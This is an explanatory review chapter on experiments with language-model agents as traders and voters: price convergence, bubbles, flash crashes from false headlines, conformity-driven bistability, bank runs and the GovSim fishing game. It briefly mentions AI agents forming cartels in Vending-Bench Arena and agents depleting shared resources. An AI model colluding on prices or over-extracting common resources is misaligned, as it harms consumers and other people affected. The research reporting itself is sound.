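The AI sellers described so far set prices, which shoppers could only accept or refuse. In financial markets, buyers name prices too, and someone who buys today may sell tomorrow. Economists have run such markets with human volunteers since the 1960s, so we can compare AI traders with people, starting with whether their prices settle.

### Do prices settle?

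Most large exchanges are double auctions. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens as soon as someone accepts the best offer on the other side. In 1962, the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading this way soon trade near the price at which supply equals demand, even though each trader knows only what the goods are worth to them.

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with AI agents. The eleven buyers had price limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, as did the eleven sellers. Six buyers and six sellers were willing to trade at $2, so theory predicts six trades per round at about that price. One language model ran all 22 traders. In each round, traders got up to 300 turns in total, assigned at random, and each trader could make one trade. Each model was tested in ten runs of five rounds.

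In the table, dispersion is the typical distance between trade prices and $2, as a percentage of $2:

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |
| People (Smith, 1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not reported |

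By the last round, a typical trade was 7 cents away from $2 among people and 23 cents away among GPT-5.4 mini agents. Trades among agents using the two larger models were even further from $2.

The agents lost most of their gains by haggling. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents rarely accepted an offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap one cent at a time takes at least 100 turns, a third of the round, and produces one trade.

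It is therefore unclear whether these markets fail to settle or just settle slowly, and Struski and colleagues leave the question open. A longer round would probably let GPT-5.4 agents complete more trades. Dispersion among GPT-5.4 mini agents fell quickly at first but barely changed over the last three rounds (12.6%, 13.6% and 11.7%). Five rounds are too few to tell whether it had levelled off or was still falling. The human figures are also uncertain, because they seem to come from a single session.

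Slow convergence matters for detecting cartels like those in Vending-Bench Arena, because investigators often treat prices above the competitive level as a sign of collusion. The average price among GPT-5.4 mini agents was still above that level in round 5, at $2.13. Struski and colleagues argue that such a gap can't count as evidence of collusion until we know what prices AI agents settle at without colluding.

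### Which models produce bubbles?

Each trader in Smith's experiment had a fixed price limit, but what a buyer will pay for a share of stock depends partly on what others may pay later, and mistaken forecasts can come true.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested this with an experiment first run on people in 2008. Six agents forecast the price of a share for 50 periods and earn more the more accurate they are. Their forecasts also set the price:

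price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the share's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a forecast 40 above the fundamental value misses the price by only about 2.

The pull towards 60 is weak. If all the agents forecast the last price they had seen, a gap between the price and 60 would take about 14 periods to halve. If they forecast a gap more than 5% larger than the last one, the gap grows. Only a cap of 1,000 on forecasts stops this growth, and agents learn about the cap when they try to exceed it.

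Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. With the same model running all six agents, 15 models behaved as follows:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40% of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma |

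People produced bubbles in five of six sessions. Saxena and colleagues think bubbles form only among agents of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't work out the fundamental value. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its reasoning. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, made bubbles larger or smaller in a different simulated market by changing the agents' prompts.

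Some models may have priced the share correctly because they already knew the experiment. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment and its main result when asked. Saxena and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings, because no model could say how high the original bubbles rose and none reproduced the human results exactly.

### Mixed markets

Tests of each model alone did not predict whether a given run of a mixed market would produce a bubble. Alone, almost every model either always produced a bubble or never did. Saxena and colleagues then put six models together, one agent each. Two of them (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think) had always produced bubbles, and four never had. Bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs under identical conditions.

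The steadier models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also joined in the bubbles. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 655, but it did. Saxena and colleagues studied this by placing one of these models among five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned too little. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned about what the others would forecast and earned 67% more than GPT-5 Mini did in the same position. It also made bubbles rise and burst faster, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down.

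A short test would have missed some of the bubbles in the six-model market. Six of the 50 runs were fairly calm for 25 periods and then formed a bubble. Fifteen were calm throughout, and nine had some volatility but no bubble. An evaluator who stopped at period 25 would have seen between 21 and 30 calm runs and could not have known from prices alone that six of them would later form bubbles.

This is not clear evidence of bistability, because a bubble isn't a stable state if the price eventually falls back. Calm may be a metastable state that would end in every run if the market continued long enough, or some runs may have settled at 60 for good. Running the same market for several hundred periods would help distinguish these possibilities.

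Bubbles might also depend on a threshold in the share of bubble-prone agents. They formed in about half of runs when two of the six agents were bubble-prone and in every run when five were. But the other agents differed between these experiments, and nobody has tested three or four bubble-prone agents.

### How many AI traders does a crash need?

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked for a threshold in the number of traders. They first measured how three models trade. Each model saw 108 market situations three times, holding 300 shares each time. Half of the situations included a false headline. When the headline appeared, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. They nearly always sold all 300 shares.

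Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market in which agents act with these measured probabilities. The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock, worth $100 a share. Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. Other participants, the value traders, buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Orders move the price more when the market is already volatile. In this simulation, a flash crash is a fall to at least 5% below the stock's value, a little over half the size of the 2010 flash crash.

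With DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model the agents used. To check that the measured probabilities were a fair substitute for the model itself, Wang and Saxena also had GPT-5.6 Luna make each agent's decisions after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400.

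A rough calculation suggests that much of the sharpness of this apparent collapse threshold comes from how Wang and Saxena define a crash. The headline reaches 14 in 15 agents, so 200 agents sell about 56,000 shares in four minutes, or 233 a second. Value traders buy at that rate when the price is $2.92 below the shares' value. The same arithmetic predicts that steadily selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.5%, and the simulation produced a 2.6% fall.

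By this estimate, the price falls 1.5% with 100 agents, 2.9% with 200 and 5.8% with 400. With 400 agents, the average fall at the lowest point was 9.6%, because orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares and several close together briefly push the price lower. The pressure on the price grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the crash rate jumps because the resulting fall crosses the 5% line. There is no sign that the market enters a different phase there.

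Such changes are abrupt in some rule-based models and smooth in others. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets* (2026) varies how much traders copy one another and how easily the market absorbs orders, and reports a smooth change from calm to stress. It also cites an earlier model by Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen that has a true phase transition when feedback becomes strong enough.

The number of agents needed for a crash grows with market depth, the number of shares the market can absorb for a given change in price. When Wang and Saxena made the market two, five and ten times deeper, 0 to 24% of runs crashed with 200 agents per unit of depth, and 96% to 100% crashed with 300. At 200 agents per unit, crashes are less likely in a deeper market because each order is a smaller part of the total, which smooths out bunching in the orders.

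Whether the market crashes therefore depends on the number of agents per unit of depth. One unit is roughly the depth of a thinly traded stock. At five units, 1,500 agents crashed the market in every run. That is about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026, although to cause such a crash they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model.

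Less synchronised trading raises the crash threshold. When agents decided at intervals ranging from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Mixing the three models did little to prevent crashes.

### Crashes that feed on falling prices

A market can also crash without a false headline if its agents sell because the price is falling. DeepSeek agents did this when their positions had lost money. A steady sale of 120,000 shares, which lowered the price by 2.6% on its own, led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300. It took 800 Gemini agents to reach 92%. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna agents ignored price changes and didn't make the fall worse. But when Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities,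 including a momentum trader who sells as prices fall, the same sale led to a flash crash in every run with 400 Luna agents.

This is closer to the feedback in Mark 0, where shrinking output reduces the spending that supports it. The thresholds are much less certain than those for the headline, because they depend on how often each model sells in a handful of situations, and Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each. When they resampled those answers, the crash rate ranged from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents.

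They then tested several automatic limits. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Agents and limits | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
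| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. The loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. Both work without calling the language model, which may take minutes to respond. One drawback is that the freeze halted agents even in an hour with no shock, 0.6 times on average for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for 400 Gemini agents.

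A loss limit has to halt an agent's trading but let it keep its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced this halt with a rule that sold the agent's position at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

The trading pause that US exchanges already use never started in 300 runs with the headline. It starts when the price moves too far from its average over the previous five minutes, but the agents sold slowly enough that the average fell along with the price.

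Testing a calm market for longer would not have revealed any of this. GPT-5.6 Luna agents make no trades in an hour without a shock, so the price looks equally steady with 100 agents or 800.

### Why a larger AI share can improve prices

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more AI trading usually makes prices more accurate. Ross, So and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a stock whose value jumps from 100 to 120 and later drops to 90. They began with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and replaced a growing proportion of them with AI agents. As that proportion rose, the average gap between price and value fell steadily for all three models tested. When every trader was an AI agent, the gap was between 1.3 and 2.1.

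The benefit disappeared when all the agents read the same misleading commentary. In every round, they read eight comments saying that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. The pricing error then grew with the proportion of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

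Ross and colleagues explain the danger with a formula for the part of trading that doesn't correct the price. If the traders' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term vanishes as N grows, but the second remains. In a separate test of seven models, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. So no matter how many such models trade together, their average is at most about as reliable as the average of two independent models.

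More capable models had more closely correlated errors, but whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. This is a reason to doubt that using several providers would solve the problem. However, the finding rests on 21 pairs from only seven models, so it needs a larger test.

Ross and colleagues and Wang and Saxena agree that AI traders are dangerous when they share false information. They disagree about whether adding AI traders is dangerous in itself, and three differences in design explain most of this:

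- **Depth.** Ross and colleagues divide the effect of all orders by the number of traders. Doubling the number of identical traders therefore leaves the price unchanged, as if the market became twice as deep. Wang and Saxena keep depth fixed in their main runs, so twice as many sellers push the price down about twice as hard.
- **Information.** Agents in the first study see an estimate of the share's value in every round. Agents in the second see recent prices and sometimes a headline.
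- **Comparison.** Ross and colleagues replace traders who know nothing, so informed agents can easily improve the market. Wang and Saxena add agents to a market that already has traders who know the share's exact value.

A useful next experiment would give Wang and Saxena's agents an estimate of the share's value and gradually make it less accurate. If the crashes from falling prices disappeared when the estimate was accurate, missing information would be their main cause.

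Other studies find less herding among AI agents than these crashes might suggest. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Those trained by Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors held more varied beliefs and coordinated less.

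These results don't rule out the crashes, because Wang and Saxena's agents sell together without ever seeing one another's decisions. They respond in the same way to the same headline, so a test of whether agents copy each other would not detect this risk.

### A test with predictions made in advance

Most of these studies looked for patterns after running a market. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) published two predictions and the criteria for judging them before running the experiments with Claude Opus 4.8.

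The first prediction was that agents' wealth grows faster the more they know. Agents learn something about the result of three coin tosses and bet on it, and the winners share the pool. In theory, the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in their information, measured in nats. Seeing one coin clearly gives an agent 0.693 nats, and seeing it through a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives 0.368. The ratio of the better-informed agent's wealth to the other's should therefore grow by about 38% per round. If they started equal, the better-informed agent would be more than 400,000 times as rich after 40 rounds.

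The prediction held, with a largest deviation of 0.046 nats, just inside the permitted 0.05. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because Qian calculated both sides of the equation from the agents' stated beliefs, and the two sides are equal by definition if those beliefs are exactly right.

A live betting market was a better test. The best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. But two agents with identical information, who should have ended equally rich, did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. They tended to bet everything, so one unlucky difference between their bets could permanently bankrupt one of them, a possibility the theory had left out.

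The second prediction was that a group of agents responds smoothly to incentives. Twenty agents repeatedly choose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. One reward, with strength g, rises to a peak of 12g at position 12. Only agents at position 0, where the experimenter wants them, receive a separate bonus γ. Agents also gain from choosing the same position as their neighbours. The theory predicts that their average distance from position 0 is proportional to Vg/γ, where V measures how spread out they are.

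Qian couldn't test this prediction, because the formula applies only if the agents stay spread out, and they bunched together in all 72 runs. The table shows their average distance from position 0:

| Bonus γ at position 0 | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

All the agents chose position 0 whenever the bonus exceeded the peak reward. Otherwise, most groups ended near the peak. Close to the threshold, chance could decide the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended near the peak and one ended almost exactly at position 0. Qian calls this bistability, but one exception in eight 18-round runs is weak evidence that both states would last.

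The smooth theory did not help predict this group's results, but simply comparing the two payoffs predicted most of them, including the location of the threshold. The comparison also fits a further test, which Qian treats as exploratory. Each change in that test started from the same bonus of 6 and peak reward of 8.4. Raising the bonus to 6.5 had no effect. Lowering g by the same 0.5 cut the peak reward to 2.4, and all 20 agents moved to position 0 in all eight runs.

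## Two stable states in populations of AI agents

Qian's position game gave only a hint of bistability. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which AI agents take sides on political questions or judge whether claims are true. These agents don't trade, hold money or go bankrupt, so the results don't apply directly to markets.

### How conformity creates two states

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied agents that choose between two opinions, A and B. Let m be the share of agents that choose A minus the share that choose B. It is 1 if everyone chooses A, −1 if everyone chooses B and 0 if they split evenly. An agent that sees the others' choices picks A with probability

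P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Here β is the strength of conformity, not the price sensitivity it stood for in Mark 0. The agent's built-in preference for A is h, which is on the same scale as m. If h is 0.2, it takes a 60–40 majority for B to cancel the agent's preference.

When all agents follow this rule, their average choice is tanh[β(m + h)]. The population can settle only at a value of m that reproduces itself:

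m = tanh[β(m + h)].

This is a mean-field model, in which each agent responds only to the average choice. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with one another.

If agents have no preference (h = 0), the number of solutions depends on β. At β = 0.8, any majority fades. Starting from 0.5, m falls to tanh(0.4) = 0.38, then to 0.29, and eventually to 0, the only solution. At β = 1.5, a small majority grows. Starting from 0.1, m rises to 0.15, then to 0.22, and finally to about 0.86, where 93% of agents agree. A small majority for B grows in the same way until m reaches about −0.86. An even split is still a solution, but it is unstable and separates the two stable ones.

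A preference for A makes the B valley shallower, and a strong enough preference removes it. De Marzo and colleagues derive the size of preference at which this happens:

h<sub>c</sub> = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This is about 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.43 at β = 3, so stronger conformity allows a majority to override stronger preferences.

Both states are permanent only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, enough agents eventually switch by chance to move the population from one state to the other, so the states are metastable. For β = 1.5 and h = 0, the standard theory of this model implies that the typical wait before such a move grows roughly as e<sup>0.115N</sup>, where N is the number of agents. Going from 50 agents to 100 makes the wait about 300 times as long. A small test population may therefore switch back and forth while a large one stays in one state for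 longer than anyone could observe.

### Tipping a population of 50 agents

To measure β and h, De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often individual agents chose A at different splits of the others' opinions, then fitted the formula to the answers. They did this for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as gun control versus gun rights and cats versus dogs. Each agent saw the others' opinions under random names. It had no memory of earlier choices, didn't know its own current opinion and got no reward for conforming.

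The formula fitted almost all combinations well. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that allow two stable states, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. To check these predictions, De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours. They tested 20 opinion pairs per model, ten times each. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs for which populations stayed on the disfavoured side from those for which they moved to the favoured side.

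One pair contrasts gender self-identification with biological sex classification. When 50 Gemma agents started evenly split, they always came to favour self-identification. When 90% started out favouring biological sex classification, almost every run kept that majority. When 70% did, some runs ended up favouring biological sex classification and others self-identification. Gemma agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up favouring renewables, whatever the initial split.

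De Marzo and colleagues then added agents with a fixed opinion to the 50 ordinary ones and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 fixed agents moved the population to the other side, and it stayed there after they left. On the energy question, even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect. The conditions were the same after the fixed agents left as before they were added, so only the population's history can explain why it didn't return to its original side on the gender question.

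The number of fixed agents needed to tip a population depends on which option they support. According to De Marzo and colleagues' equations, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, it takes 15 fixed supporters of B to tip 50 agents away from A, but only 6 fixed supporters of A to tip them back. Between those thresholds, both states are possible.

De Marzo and colleagues traced this hysteresis loop by gradually changing the fixed agents from 30 supporters of B to 30 supporters of A and back. Gemma's opinion on the gender question followed different paths in the two directions. Across all models, the observed tipping points were on average close to the predicted ones, although individual points were scattered and the paper gives no average error.

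The loop is weaker evidence of two stable states than it looks, because the populations had little time to settle. After each change in the number of fixed agents, De Marzo and colleagues made 50 updates before measuring, asking one randomly chosen agent each time. On average, 36% of the 50 agents would not have been asked. A population that lags behind changing conditions can trace a loop even if it has only one stable state. The runs from different starting points and the withdrawal of the fixed agents are better evidence, because conditions stayed constant while the populations were observed.

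The boundary also depends on the prompt's wording and the number of agents. All five versions of the prompt produced the S-shaped response, but some changed β and h enough that an opinion pair might have two stable states under one wording and only one stable state under another. As populations grew to as many as 500 agents, conformity stayed about the same or increased, while preferences tended to weaken. A test with 50 agents could therefore understate the risk in a larger population.

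### Beliefs that outlast their supporters

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested whether a belief survives after the pressure that established it is gone. They used claims the model can't check, such as "Tomorrow it will be 45°C in Boston". They measured how often an agent adopts a claim when a given number of its ten peers accept it, and how often an agent that already believes the claim continues to.

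They then placed 30 agents on a network, increased the share of permanent believers from zero to 40%, and reduced it to zero again. Once the population had reached full belief, it stayed there even with no permanent believers left. The table shows the area between the path up and the path down, averaged over 15 runs:

| Model and topic | Plausible claim | Borderline claim | Implausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
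| Qwen2.5 3B, temperature (22, 35 or 45°C) | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.252 |
| Mistral 7B, temperature (22, 35 or 45°C) | 0.000 | 0.159 | 0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, commute (35 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours) | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.248 |

The hysteresis grows as claims become less plausible because it takes more pressure to establish belief in them. Belief stayed complete for every claim as the pressure was reduced, so the larger hysteresis isn't evidence that agents hold implausible beliefs more firmly. Banerjee and Moghaddas never reached the point at which a belief collapses, and finding it would require adding permanent disbelievers.

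Part of the persistence may come from the prompt's wording. Banerjee and Moghaddas tell existing believers that they currently believe the claim, then ask whether they maintain or abandon it. This wording can't explain De Marzo and colleagues' results, because their agents didn't know their own opinions. Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated only 20 steps, so a belief that looks permanent could still fade later.

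A short instruction can prevent the belief from spreading. Agents described as highly sceptical and independent never adopted even the plausible claim, however many peers accepted it, while agents described as trusting and socially attuned adopted even an implausible one after a single peer did.

### Predicting thresholds from single agents

If evaluators could predict a collapse threshold by asking single agents a few thousand questions, they wouldn't need to run a whole population until it failed. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, tested this, saving the prediction in a time-stamped file before running any groups.

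Each group had 32 agents that judged whether a claim about climate change was true. In each round, an agent read messages from some of the other 31 and then answered. Reading fewer messages weakens the group's influence, so an agent's initial leaning matters more. Fukushima used 31,824 single queries to measure how Llama 3.1 8B responds to messages for and against a claim. The measurements implied that a wrong consensus would become impossible if agents read messages from fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents on average.

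The prediction failed. In 1,414 runs of eight rounds each, the correct answer won less than half the time from every starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with it, it won in 28–45% of runs. When at most eight agents started with it, a wrong consensus formed in 98% of runs if agents read about ten messages and in 75% if they read about four. Fukushima had set 20% as the level that would mark the threshold.

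The main error was to assume that the model's leaning would be the same for every claim. With no messages to read, its average leaning on the 17 claims used for the measurements gave it a 72% chance of answering correctly, but the chance was only 54–63% on the four claims used in the group experiment. This weaker leaning was not enough to offset the messages for the wrong side, which were more persuasive than those for the right side. When Fukushima used the correct leaning for each claim, the same calculation reproduced the final share of correct agents with a typical error of 9 percentage points.

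The wording of the claims explains much of this. All four claims were false, and Llama tended to agree with any claim it was given. When Fukushima replaced each claim with its opposite, which was true, the groups still agreed, and 98–100% of agents ended up correct.

The length of the runs caused another error. The figure of 6.4 sources describes where a group would eventually end up, but a group near the threshold changes slowly. Fukushima calculated that, even if the original measurements had been right for the new claims, an eight-round test would have put the threshold at about five sources. An evaluator therefore needs to calculate the model's prediction for the length of the test, not just for the long run.

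The same method worked much better for Qwen3 8B. Fukushima tested eight claims at two reading limits and correctly predicted whether there would be one stable state or two in 15 of the 16 conditions. In the 11 conditions with two stable states, the method also predicted the share of agents that must start out correct for the group to reach the correct answer, with an average error of 0.04, or about one agent in 32. Fukushima calculated the final version of these predictions after the group runs, but used only data from single agents.

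Single-agent measurements can also fail because agents differ in how many others they see. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) studied networks of 1,000 Mistral 7B agents that decide whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts have shared it. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but 20–94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

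Baumann and Starnini's calculation predicted how far posts would spread and where the tipping points were when they measured the response separately for each number of contacts. Averaging over the number of contacts often put the tipping point too low. In a network with a few very well-connected agents, the average error in the share of agents reached was between 17 and 38 percentage points. Agents couldn't take back a post, so the experiment tests threshold predictions but can't show hysteresis.

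AI sellers may similarly see anything from two rivals' prices to every rival's price. A threshold calculated from how they respond to one amount of information may be wrong when they see more or less.

### Copying when money is at stake

Traders can also copy one another, but how much AI agents conform on political opinions is a poor guide to how much they will copy when trading. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a trading experiment originally run on 32 financial professionals. Agents using four language models followed their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. When the agents ignored that information, they traded against the trend instead of joining it.

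Instructions can change how readily agents follow others. Hansen and Lee's agents did follow others when copying was the best choice and they had extra guidance on maximising profit. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026), Qwen agents told to follow the herd switched to the most popular trading style on weaker evidence, while some other models hardly responded to the instruction. An evaluator would therefore have to measure β separately for each model, prompt and type of decision.

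Price changes can also end a majority. Suppose A means buying a share and B means selling it, and the price keeps rising while buyers outnumber sellers. Ross and colleagues found that AI traders who can see an accurate estimate of a share's value tend to correct the price, so overpricing should push h towards selling. At β = 1.5, the buying majority would collapse once h fell to about −0.14. The price would then fall until h reached about 0.14 and buyers became the majority again.

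This extension of the conformity equation predicts repeated booms and crashes instead of two lasting states. If β were below 1, the price would settle. Both predictions are derived from the equation, not from experiments, and they assume that traders have a good estimate of the share's value and enough money to act on it.

### When leaving makes others leave

Some markets have the opposite feedback, in which each person's choice gives others a financial reason to do the same. In the investment fund that Anand and colleagues model, the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay investors who leave early. Every 1 it pays out costs it 1 + λ. If W of N investors leave, the payoff to each one who stays is multiplied by

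(N − W(1 + λ)) / (N − W).

Suppose there are 100 investors, λ is 0.5, and each can take 1 now or wait for 1.5. If nobody leaves, waiting pays 1.5. If 40 leave, waiting and leaving pay the same. If 50 leave, waiting pays only 0.75, so everyone who can leave should. The fund therefore has two stable states even if no investor has any tendency to conform.

Anand and colleagues' language-model investors didn't always reach one of these two outcomes. When the fund's prospects were neither very good nor very bad, only some investors left, because their beliefs differed. But each investor made only one decision, so none could react as others left.

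In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) studied such a process over time. In one simulation, 15 depositors decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. The bank would survive if enough of them stayed, but it failed in 77% of runs. In another, lenders decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower, and 83% of runs ended in default. The agents saw only the overall financial state from the previous round, not one another's individual decisions, so the failures didn't require them to copy one another directly.

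Fu and colleagues tested seven language models, with five runs each. The bank failed in every run with four of the models. The overall failure rate implies that with at least two of the other three, the bank failed in some runs and survived in others under the same conditions. This fits the idea of two stable states, but a failed bank can't reopen in the simulation, so the runs can't show whether depositors would come back.

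The speed of the response matters because every withdrawal weakens the bank. When Fu and colleagues let depositors form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. These agreements worked best when many agents joined early. Deposit insurance may have a similar effect by giving depositors less reason to withdraw. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones.

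Budgets and bankruptcy could also make the effects of a temporary disturbance permanent. A trader who bets against a rising price may be right that the asset is overpriced but run out of money before the price falls. The remaining traders would then be those who had joined the majority, and they would face less opposition. In an opinion experiment, by contrast, an agent can disagree with the majority forever without losing money.

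### A test in a market

The most direct test would add fixed traders to the simulated stock market that Ross and colleagues used. These traders would sell in every round for, say, 50 rounds and then leave. The experimenter would continue for several hundred rounds to see whether the price returned to the share's value. Three versions of the market would help identify the cause if it didn't:

| Version | What traders see | Can traders go bankrupt? |
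|---|---|---|
| Prices only | The price and an estimate of the share's value | No |
| Visible choices | The same, plus how many others bought or sold | No |
| Visible choices and bankruptcy | The same as with visible choices | Yes |

If the price recovered when traders saw only prices but stayed low once they could see others' choices, copying would be the likely cause. If it stayed low only when traders could go bankrupt, the more likely cause would be the loss of potential buyers.

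The version with prices only is an important control because a market's history can matter without copying. One possible reason, discussed in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a trader who bought at a high price may behave differently from one who bought at a low price, even if both see the same market today.

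The experimenter should also run each version from two starting points, one with mostly buyers and one with mostly sellers, to check whether both lead to the same price. Before running the market, the experimenter could measure how often a single agent buys at different prices and when it sees different numbers of other buyers. The experimenter could then use these measurements to predict how many fixed sellers are needed to tip the market within the planned number of rounds.

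## Failures that appear late in long runs of AI agents

An experiment's result can depend on the number of rounds planned. In GovSim, a game in which AI agents share a resource, some groups that did well over the usual 12 rounds lost the resource when researchers extended the game to 120. GovSim has no prices or trade, but as in a market, each agent decides for itself and the result depends on all their decisions.

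### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that tests whether language models can share a resource without using it up. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and never recovers. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

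The agents can together take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If they take 55 tons every month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, 70 and 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month. But if they take 55% of the stock each month, it shrinks by only 10% a month. The lake still holds 28 tons after 12 months and doesn't collapse until month 29, so this group would count as a success in a 12-month run.

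Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed much faster, and several emptied the lake in the first month of every run. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of runs. That fell to 33% when a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. Some later models do better. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) found that models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size.

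### The same game for 120 rounds

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, made the game harder by removing the conversation. Five copies of a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B, played 50 games of each version with each of seven sets of reasoning instructions. The table shows how much of the 12-round game the resource survived, on average, under five of them:

| Instructions to each agent | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
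|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of Scene: work out a fair division from what everyone can see | 99% | 72% | 85% |
| CFD: reject plans that rest on an arbitrary convention | 84% | 50% | 44% |
| HypMinds: test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| Classic Theory of Mind: predict the others, then respond | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| ReAct: take the most useful action | 47% | 21% | 12% |

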